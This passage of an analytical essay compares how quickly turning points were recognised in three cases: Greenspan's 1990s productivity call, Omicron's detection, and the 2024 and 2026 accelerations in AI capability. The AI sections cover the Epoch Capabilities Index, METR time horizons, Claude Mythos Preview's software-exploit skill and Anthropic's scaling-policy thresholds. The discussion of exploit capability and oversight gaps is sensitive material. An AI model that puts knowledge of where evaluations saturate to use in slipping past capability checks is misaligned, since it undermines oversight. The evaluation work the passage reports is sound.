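Greenspan relied partly on what business leaders told him about how computers were changing their factories. Such stories are weak evidence on their own, because executives who have just bought expensive equipment want to believe it works. He also looked for contradictions in the official figures. In 1993 they showed productivity rising by 4.5 to 5% in manufacturing but falling in business as a whole, which implied a strangely poor performance in the rest of business.

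Profits gave him another check. If labour is a firm's main cost, then roughly:

*growth in productivity = growth in hourly pay − growth in prices + growth in profit margins*

Suppose hourly pay rises by 4%, prices rise by 1% and margins stay the same. Productivity must then have risen by about 3%, and by more if margins have widened. If the official figure is 1%, at least one of the numbers is wrong. In the mid-1990s profits were rising strongly, and Greenspan concluded that the productivity figure was wrong. In December 1995 he told the committee that "the data are lousy".

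In 1996 Greenspan asked two Fed economists, Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, to examine the figures sector by sector. They found that measured productivity in unincorporated service businesses had fallen by about half a percent a year for two decades. Few people found this plausible, and suspicion fell on the price indexes used to calculate real output. Greenspan later called the study his main research evidence against colleagues who wanted to raise interest rates immediately. The study gave good reason to distrust the official figures, but it did not show that productivity growth had accelerated in 1995, because a measurement error that had lasted twenty years could have understated growth by the same amount throughout.

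Better evidence of the benefits of computers already existed. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt had studied several hundred large firms from 1987 to 1991 and estimated that computers returned nearly 50% a year after depreciation. They had presented the work at the Fed, but committee members rarely discussed academic papers.

The Fed's staff were the main sceptics. In August 1992 one of them, David Stockton, warned that productivity always jumps early in a recovery. In the early 1980s many people had mistaken such a jump for a better trend, and growth had then disappointed. The objection was sound in 1992 but weakened as the expansion went on. Yet the staff raised their estimate of trend productivity growth only slowly, from 1% in 1992 to 1.5% in May 1998 and about 2.25% by June 1999, and private forecasters were even slower. Governor Laurence Meyer thought even the staff's last increase was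 too large.

Greenspan's success looks less impressive when one compares the dates. He first suggested an acceleration in December 1992, but by May 1998 he dated the break to 1995, more than two years after that suggestion. If the Fed had declared an acceleration in 1992, it would have raised a false alarm by his own later dating. He called it only a possibility, and even in December 1995 he expected that nobody would be sure for another five to ten years. But if growth had stayed slow, people might now remember him as one more optimist misled by a recovery. His later failure to see the danger in housing also suggests that he had no general gift for spotting regime changes.

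Greenspan could not prove that productivity was growing faster, but he had a way to act on his suspicion. If he was right, inflation would stay low even as unemployment fell. The Fed could therefore leave interest rates alone and watch prices, though rate changes work slowly, so a mistake might have taken time to correct. Inflation repeatedly came in below the staff's forecasts, which gradually strengthened his case. The sceptics saw the same inflation figures, but most gave more weight to a productivity series that Greenspan had specific reasons to doubt.

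Even after committee members agreed on the change, they still had to decide how to respond. By 1999 they worried that households and firms expecting higher incomes would spend the money before the extra output arrived, which could push up inflation. The acceleration, previously a reason to keep rates low, became an argument for raising them, and the committee agreed to an increase that August.

### Omicron and the missing signal

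On 26 November 2021, two days after South Africa reported a new variant of the Covid-19 virus, WHO named it Omicron and classed it as a "variant of concern", its highest category.

The first clue came from a partial failure in a routine test. Many South African laboratories used a test that checked for three of the virus's genes. Omicron had a small deletion in the gene for its spike protein, so the test failed to detect that gene. It still detected the other two, so patients got correct positive results, but laboratories could see that one signal was missing.

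Scientists already knew what this could mean, because an earlier variant, Alpha, had the same deletion and they had used the missing signal to track it. Delta, which caused almost all South African infections by the middle of 2021, lacked the deletion, so positive tests with the missing signal had become rare and their return was easy to notice. If one positive test in a hundred lost the signal by accident, a laboratory with 100 positive tests would expect one such result, and the chance of ten or more would be less than one in a million. A cluster of them would therefore justify sequencing the samples.

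Staff at a private laboratory in Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg and Pretoria, noticed the missing signal in early November. On 19 November the laboratory sequenced eight samples and found unusually many mutations. The national institute for communicable diseases confirmed the result within days, and scientists in Botswana independently found the same variant in samples from foreign travellers. South Africa told WHO on 24 November and announced the discovery the next day.

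The laboratory could move this quickly because much of the organisation was already in place. In 2020 South Africa had set up a network of public laboratories, private laboratories and universities to track changes in the virus, building on years of research into HIV and tuberculosis. The network had already identified the Beta variant in December 2020. Its members knew whom to call, and they did not have to argue with officials about whether they could examine samples, as the Seattle researchers had in February 2020.

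Other countries already had the variant. Dutch health officials later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's announcement. But Europe was in the middle of a large Delta wave, which made a few Omicron infections hard to notice. In Gauteng, cases had been very low, and the new variant soon caused a visible rise. Sequencing capacity alone does not explain why South Africa noticed first, because several European countries sequenced a much larger share of their cases.

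WHO declared Omicron a variant of concern before anyone knew how severe it was or how well vaccines would work against it. It relied on the variant's mutations, the rise in cases and early signs that Omicron could reinfect people who had already had Covid-19. WHO also had lower alert categories, which its emergency committee had lacked in January 2020. It placed Omicron under monitoring on 24 November 2021 and moved it to the top category two days later. Lower categories also make false alarms less harmful. In August 2021 WHO listed another variant, Mu, as one "of interest", and Mu never displaced Delta worldwide.

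The two days between South Africa's report and WHO's decision were only the last part of the delay. About three weeks passed between the first odd test results and that decision. Genome comparisons suggest that the known Omicron samples had a common ancestor in early October, so the variant had probably been spreading for about seven weeks by then.

Luck shortened the delay considerably. The laboratories had not chosen their test to find Omicron, and the signal would have been far less useful if Alpha had still been common. In early 2022 a closely related form of Omicron, BA.2, spread around the world, and most BA.2 samples lacked the deletion. If BA.2 had arrived first, the test results would have looked normal. The South African network would probably still have found it through routine sequencing or the rise in cases, but it would have had no early hint about which samples to sequence.

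## The 2024 acceleration in AI capabilities

South African laboratories were already using the test that revealed Omicron when the variant arrived, but the two measures that now show the 2024 acceleration in AI capabilities did not exist when it began. METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, and Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) that autumn. Researchers found the acceleration in retrospect, about 20 months after it seems to have begun.

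### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Developers test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Weak models score close to 0% on a benchmark, and the best models often score close to 100% within a year or two, so the scores no longer show how far apart models are. Older and newer models have also rarely been tested on the same benchmarks.

The ECI uses a method that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original version, which has four steps:

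1. Collect as many scores as possible. The first data set had 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.
2. Give each model an unknown capability C, and each benchmark an unknown difficulty D and slope a.
3. Assume that these three numbers determine the score a model should get on a benchmark.
4. Let a computer find the values that come closest to reproducing all the scores at once.

The formula in the third step is:

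*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))*

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
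|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI sharply separates models with abilities near its difficulty but does little to separate much weaker or stronger ones, while WeirdML separates models less sharply over a wider range. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take.

Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. According to its *FAQ*, a score means nothing by itself, but a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index was new, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. The two measures are closely related, and Ho and colleagues' capability estimates alone accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

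### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking out a particular type of file from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. One of the longest, making a financial program run faster, takes about a working day. The researchers paid experienced professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. They then gave each model about eight attempts at every task.

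A model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The researchers fitted a curve to this decline to find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. That length was 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025.

If a model's time horizon doubles, the model can complete tasks that take people twice as long, still with a 50% chance of success. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that this does not mean the model can work unattended for that long. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for an 80% success rate was four to six times shorter than for 50%, and that models did worse on tasks with less structure and less feedback.

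### The break in the two series

To look for a change of pace, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record on the index. It fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint. The best fit put it at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

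The date is uncertain. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on randomly resampled data, 90% of the estimated dates fell between March 2023 and August 2024. The line with a break scored better than a single straight line in 90% of the resamples on one standard criterion, and in about 80% on a stricter one. Both criteria penalise extra parameters, because two lines always fit past data at least as well as one.

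Epoch AI found a similar break in METR's data, with growth about 40% faster from October 2024. METR did not choose this date itself.

If 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the horizon would double every 7 months at the ECI's old pace and every 4 months at its new pace. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update with 228 tasks, found that the horizon doubled every 196 days (about 6.4 months) over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days (about 2.9 months) among models released since 2024. The first figure is close to the ECI-based estimate, and the second is a little faster.

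The scores of OpenAI's models show how this looked from one release to the next:

| Released | Model | ECI | Time horizon on METR's original tasks (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 5 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.3 | 7 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 135.2 | 22 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | 39 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 146.8 | 91 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 137 |

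In the 13 months before the breakpoint, these scores hardly moved. The estimates for GPT-4 are rough, with a 90% range from 115 to 133 on the index. Even so, an observer in April 2024 would have had more reason to suspect a slowdown than an acceleration. The old rate of 8.3 points a year averages the large step up to GPT-4 and the flat year after it.

### How long recognition took

No institution was responsible for declaring an AI acceleration, so the recognition delay has to run to the first clear public statement by anyone.

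In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of seven months since 2019 and said the trend might have sped up in 2024. Their report came eleven months after the ECI's breakpoint and five months after the one in METR's data. They had little confidence in the faster trend because it rested on only seven frontier models.

In October 2025, Ho and colleagues' paper on the method behind the ECI still described the rise in capabilities as linear and extrapolated a single rate to 2028. Epoch AI reported the break in late December. The recognition delay was therefore about 20 months for the ECI (16 to 33 months, given the uncertainty about the breakpoint) and about 14 months for METR's time horizon. METR published its own faster estimates a month after Epoch AI's report.

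Observing, the first of the five steps, took most of this time. For about the first 18 months, nobody had the index. Individual benchmark scores were public, but each benchmark covered too short a range to show a long trend. Once Epoch AI had the series, it found the break within a few months.

An index in place in April 2024 would still have needed time to detect the acceleration. Van Norden calculated that detecting a doubling of Canadian productivity growth would take six quarters. This is only a rough guide, because AI data behave differently, but it suggests that 20 months was not unusually slow for a test that waits for statistical proof. Epoch AI's search excluded breakpoints in the last tenth of the period.

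METR's time horizon may be less useful for detecting the next break. METR reported in February 2026 that models had nearly exhausted even its larger set of tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule of excluding models with horizons above 16 hours from the trend line, so the most capable models cannot change its slope.

### The reports of a slowdown

In November 2024, seven months after the breakpoint, several news organisations reported that AI progress was slowing. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a much smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, had levelled off. Labs had long improved their models mainly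 by making this stage bigger.

The reports were largely right about pretraining. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it scored 137.2 on the ECI, 11 points above GPT-4, which was almost two years older. That is a gain of about 6 points a year, slower than even the old trend. GPT-4.5 also scored 5 points below o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

The faster progress came from reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. OpenAI had released o1-preview two months before the reports, and Reuters described the new approach in the same article. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) notes the irony that the faster trend began while people were saying pretraining had hit a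 wall.

So the journalists had good sources and accurate information, but it was about the process that had driven progress until then. In a regime change, it is easy to mistake a slowdown in the old process for a slowdown in overall progress, because the people who know most about that process are the first to see it weaken.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

A line with a break can fit past data well and still predict badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) therefore compared eight curves by how well each predicted data not used to fit it. One was a single straight line, another was a line with at most one break, and a third used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The other five were smooth curves that get steeper over time, ranging from one that bends only slightly to one that reaches infinity at a finite date.

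For the ECI, the researchers fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured how far off its predictions were over the next six months. They then added one observation at a time, repeating the process to the end of the series. They did the same for METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML.

| Measure | Did progress accelerate? |
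|---|---|
| ECI | Yes |
| METR's time horizon | Yes |
| Mathematics index | Yes |
| WeirdML index | No, a single straight line predicted best |

Across the first three measures, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. If this is right, 2024 brought both a capability jump and an acceleration. But the comparison benefits from hindsight, because nobody could have drawn the second line in June 2024, when there were no reasoning models.

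Several smooth curves also predicted well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. These curves also make the breakpoint less certain. If progress had been speeding up gradually for years, the acceleration had no single start date, and the 20-month figure depends partly on the choice to fit straight lines.

The dates do not match perfectly either, because even the latest plausible breakpoint on the ECI, in August 2024, comes before the release of o1-preview that September. Labs may already have been using more reinforcement learning in earlier models. Epoch AI's method may also have placed the breakpoint too early. It required the two fitted lines to meet, so if capabilities jumped suddenly in September, the second line would start climbing before the jump.

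WeirdML, the most useful exception, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that labs have not trained their models for such conditions. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, which may be too little to detect a break. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The acceleration may have been much weaker in work that is hard to check.

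### Could both measures share one distortion?

A more basic objection is that AI capability has no natural unit. If a ruler's marks were a centimetre apart up to 130 and half a centimetre apart above that, a plant growing at a constant speed would seem to double its growth rate at 130. The ECI could have the same problem, because its spacing depends on an assumed curve linking capability to scores, and nobody can check that spacing against capability itself.

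The marks might have moved closer together in 2024 because benchmark designers want tests that separate the best current models. From 2024 on, many new benchmarks covered mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. METR's original task set also joined two different collections, one of very short tasks of up to 30 seconds and one of longer tasks, and Kwa and colleagues noticed that success rates changed abruptly between them. If both measures came to depend more on the new models' strengths at about the same time, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems. The straight line in WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, would also fit this explanation.

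METR's update shows that its estimates depend on the choice of tasks. With the new tasks, the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the two sets of models were mostly the same. METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and used estimates for the rest.

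Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked for such distortions in METR's data. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and compared it with the time people needed. Difficulty generally rose with human time, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through most of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2024, which probably made that year's progress look faster than it was.

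The easy stretch cannot explain the later growth, which took place well above the 30-minute mark. In METR's updated figures, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every four months, but the range for Claude Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated a measure of ability that does not depend on human times, and after rescaling it was almost identical to METR's original curve.

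These checks make it unlikely that METR's method of converting difficulty into time accounts for the whole acceleration in its data. They do not rule out a distortion from the choice of tasks, because the alternative measure uses the same tasks. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking both specific milestones and economic effects, though economic effects are harder to measure and slower to appear, even if more meaningful.

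### How far forecasters fell short

Forecasters were underestimating AI well before 2024. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, describes MATH, a benchmark of competition problems whose creators thought AI would need new kinds of breakthroughs to reach human level. Models soon beat even the most aggressive predictions that specialist forecasters had registered. In early 2023 an economics professor bet that no AI would reliably get an A in his exam before 2029, and he conceded three months later. Because these errors came before the breakpoint, later underestimates cannot by themselves prove that progress accelerated.

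Missing an acceleration makes forecasting errors larger. If the time horizon doubles every four months instead of every seven, a forecaster who assumes the old trend will underestimate the horizon by a factor of about four after 18 months.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* shows how hard it was to adjust, even for a forecaster who suspected a change. The old trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster allowed for a faster trend and raised the median forecast to 24 hours. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so a single doubling over the rest of the year would reach the new forecast. The estimate was rough, because METR had few tasks that long.

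Benchmark designers have also misjudged the pace. According to Karnofsky, many built tests they expected to stay difficult for a long time. SuperGLUE, a harder replacement for a language test that had become obsolete within about a year, lasted only two years before AI systems passed the human score. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score had risen from 2% to around 25% by January 2025.

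All these errors were underestimates, as one would expect if people relied on an outdated trend. But Karnofsky set out to show that AI had been surprising, so his examples are not a fair sample of all forecasts.

Open mathematics problems test AI capability without relying on a scale, because a problem is either solved or not. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so AI was not just refuting conjectures that a single counterexample could settle.

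Some of this acceleration in revenue comes from adding the companies' revenues together. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total would have grown faster each year even if neither company's growth rate had risen. For example, if one company earns 10 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 3.6-fold in the first year and almost fivefold in the second. Revenue is also a lagging indicator, so it could not have shown when the acceleration in capabilities began.

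## Claude Mythos Preview and the jump of April 2026

When AI progress sped up in 2024, nobody had an index that could show it. By early 2026 Anthropic had its own index and could use it on a model that hardly anyone outside the company had seen. On 7 April Anthropic announced this model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not offer it to the public, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

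### Six weeks inside the company

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published report on Mythos Preview, describes the period before the model's announcement. Early results during training suggested that the model would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking a model for harmful behaviour before allowing widespread internal use, in case it damaged the company's own systems. That use began on 24 February 2026, and tests then showed how far the model's hacking skills exceeded those of earlier models.

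METR, Epoch AI and several government organisations tested Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it publicly, but Anthropic did not date these tests in the system card. In a separate post, Anthropic's security researchers described findings from about a month of testing.

The public learned of the model on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. The same day, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected organisations that maintain important software so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. These partners must have agreed to take part before the launch, so they too had some advance notice.

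### The slope-ratio test

Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI, adds many of the company's internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's public data, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones. To check for a change of pace, Anthropic kept only the models that had set a new company record. It chose a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divided the two slopes:

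*slope ratio = points gained per year after the break ÷ points gained per year before it*

A ratio of 1 means the pace has not changed. Anthropic ran the test three times, placing the break at a different recent model each time. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3.

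Simple arithmetic explains most of this range. Suppose an index rises by 1 point a month, and a new model then scores 6 points more than the trend predicts. The later line has to cover the ordinary growth since the break plus the 6 extra points:

| Time from break to new model | Rise since the break | Later slope per month | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 months | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
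| 12 months | 18 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The jump is the same in every row, but the line is steeper when the jump is spread over a shorter period. A high ratio therefore shows that the newest model is well above the old trend, but not whether the next models will improve faster. The ratio of 4.3 depends almost entirely on two models released two months apart.

In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, one reader made a similar calculation with the time horizon. Estimates from a single coding benchmark implied that the horizon had grown 5.7-fold in the 61 days since Opus 4.6. That is a doubling every 24 days, compared with METR's recent figure of about four months. The reader warned that the benchmark was too close to its maximum score to give a reliable estimate. Another replied that people should expect a much larger model to deviate from the trend.

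Anthropic tested its result by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models. It also repeated the analysis for each earlier release, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. The upward bend remained, but its size varied a lot. The choice of benchmarks was the greatest source of uncertainty, and few were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the faster pace would continue. It attributed the gains to human research, which it would not describe in public, although it gave outside reviewers more detail.

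### A jump or an acceleration?

On 16 April Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and conceded that it performed worse than Mythos Preview, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a line through its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above this line, within the usual error. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, or roughly five months of progress at the old pace.

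In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi concluded that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was a larger model, and added that Anthropic had probably waited longer than usual before evaluating it. A one-off increase in size would explain a jump even if the pace of progress had not changed.

But Opus 4.7 is weak evidence against an acceleration. Anthropic announced it only nine days after Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview had little time to speed up Opus 4.7's development. Smaller models could also stay on the old trend line while the largest ones improved faster. The slope ratio counts only record-setting models, so neither Opus 4.7 nor May's Claude Opus 4.8 could change it. On a common set of tests, Opus 4.7 scored 154.1, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 and Mythos Preview scored 158.3, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8.

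A better test came on 9 June, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model gives it 161.3 points, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. The slopes from the earlier analyses imply quite different rises over those nine weeks:

| Pace after Mythos Preview | Expected rise by 9 June |
|---|---|
| Old trend (13.6 points a year) | 2.3 |
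| Slope with the break at Opus 4.5 (28.8) | 5.0 |
| Slope with the break at Opus 4.6 (67.4) | 11.6 |
| Actual rise | 2.4 |

Anthropic concluded that its old trend had continued, shifted up by a single jump. If so, Mythos Preview was a capability jump and not the start of an acceleration. The scores are uncertain, with 95% ranges of about 157 to 165 for Mythos 5 and 156 to 163 for Mythos Preview. These ranges make the fastest pace very unlikely but are compatible with the middle one. Release dates also show only roughly when a model became capable, since Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement.

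### A time horizon of at least 16 hours

Mythos Preview was too capable for METR's tasks, so METR could not use its own measure to check Anthropic's reading. On 8 May METR added an early version of the model to its public list, with an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's estimates become unreliable above 16 hours.

The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* attributes this to METR having only five tasks, out of 228, that take people 16 hours or longer. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs enough tasks on both sides of it. With five long tasks, one more success raises the success rate among them by 20 percentage points.

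The estimates were already imprecise for weaker models. METR (2026) had put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes on its original tasks, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate for Mythos Preview was only a lower bound, because the tasks could not reliably distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one. METR's data could therefore show that the model was very capable, but not how far above the trend it was.

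Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive. A reply to the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* notes that gathering even an incomplete set of human completion times for two of METR's task collections took several researcher-years. The reply also argues that longer tasks are less valid tests, because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours is not self-contained.

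The problem returned with Mythos 5. METR ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on its abilities. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, but said that a small amount of additional evidence from Anthropic had supported this view, so METR relied partly on the company whose model it was assessing. Anthropic had also run out of hard tests. Mythos Preview had passed the company's thresholds on nearly all of its automated research tasks, so Anthropic could no longer use them to show that a model was safely below the level of concern.

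### How large was the jump in hacking skill?

Some people were sceptical of Anthropic's announcement. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, another LessWrong post, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier called it a marketing stunt. The post points out that if older models could do much the same, there would be little reason to restrict Mythos. Others took the warning seriously. *5 Takes on Mythos*, by foxphilip, lists Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, among those who voiced concern.

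Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) reviewed the public evidence. It distinguished the skill of finding software flaws from the skill of exploiting known ones.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index of how well models exploit flaws. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had found little difference between the two models, partly because they used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Glasswing partners received in April. Several of the tests were also so easy for both models that they could not reveal a gap.

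Anthropic's own results are consistent with this. Mythos Preview produced a complete exploit in about 71% of 250 trials with known flaws in a web browser, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for Opus 4.7. Almost all of its successes relied on the same two flaws, so the 71% overstates how many different flaws it could exploit. But it still did better than earlier models when Anthropic removed those two.

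The evidence on finding flaws is less clear, because no suitable benchmark existed. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations, and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. The increase is large, but people were also searching much harder, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

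Results from curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, support this doubt. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the tools the project already used. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed and considered the model as good as elite security researchers. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. That saves people time, which can matter in practice even if the number of flaws found on a fixed budget hardly changes.

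The change may also have begun before April. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Opus 4.6 as already a notable advance in February, and reports a UK government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, suggests that the model may have alerted people to a change already under way. If so, the announcement made the change look more sudden than it was, and those who relied on public information were later in recognising it than the April date suggests.

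### Which steps went quickly

Observation was the fastest of the five steps, because Anthropic was measuring the model while training it. The declaration also came early compared with the earlier cases. Six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic said publicly that the jump was larger than in most previous releases, although its staff had seen the first signs earlier.

Passing on the information is harder to judge, because without the dates of the government tests, outsiders cannot calculate how long officials waited. A government that relied on public sources waited the full six weeks. Anthropic decided whom to tell, and its staff were already using the model in their work during those weeks.

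Interpreting the evidence took longest. Anthropic understood the hacking risk within weeks, but it could not tell a one-time jump from a sustained acceleration until it had another record-setting model, two months after the announcement. Better statistics could hardly have shortened this wait. The independent review of the hacking evidence took about as long, partly because reviewers needed harder benchmarks that had not yet been released.

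Anthropic acted quickly, although no alarm rule required it to. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties precautions to capability thresholds, did not oblige it to withhold the model. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi finds it alarming that the policy missed the danger. He points out that Anthropic already knew about Mythos when it adopted a new version in February that did not make cyber risk a major category. Any policy written in advance will miss some dangers, and in this case the company's judgement made up for the gap. But another company with the same policy could have put the model on sale without breaking its own rules.

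## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, July to November 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained an alarm rule for AI research acceleration, meaning the speeding up of AI development by AI systems, though no such rule had obliged the company to withhold Claude Mythos Preview. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that it had not reached the rule's threshold, and on 10 November it declared that it had.

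### What counts as a doubling

The version of the policy that applied in these months, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. As Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to build a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other concerns the pace of progress and has three parts:

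1. Anthropic observes or expects that its models are improving twice as fast as before, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress. It compares the current pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help.
2. It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
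3. If the trend continues, the acceleration will probably grow.

Doubling the pace of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity, and the policy keeps the two apart.

The word "expects" lets Anthropic act on a forecast. Benchmark scores rise only after the research behind a new model is finished, so a company that waited for them would recognise the doubling late. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Anyone with the monthly unemployment figures can work out whether the Sahm rule has signalled a recession, while only Anthropic has all the information it uses to judge its own threshold.

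### From "not yet" to "met"

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic reports that AI has sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has already happened to it, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR judges it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the threshold |
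| 9 November | Anthropic judges that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met it |
| 10 November | Anthropic declares the threshold met, based on what it expects of future models |

The August statement comes from Anthropic's Risk Report, which covered its models as of 15 July. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that these included Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that by then Claude was writing most of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems.

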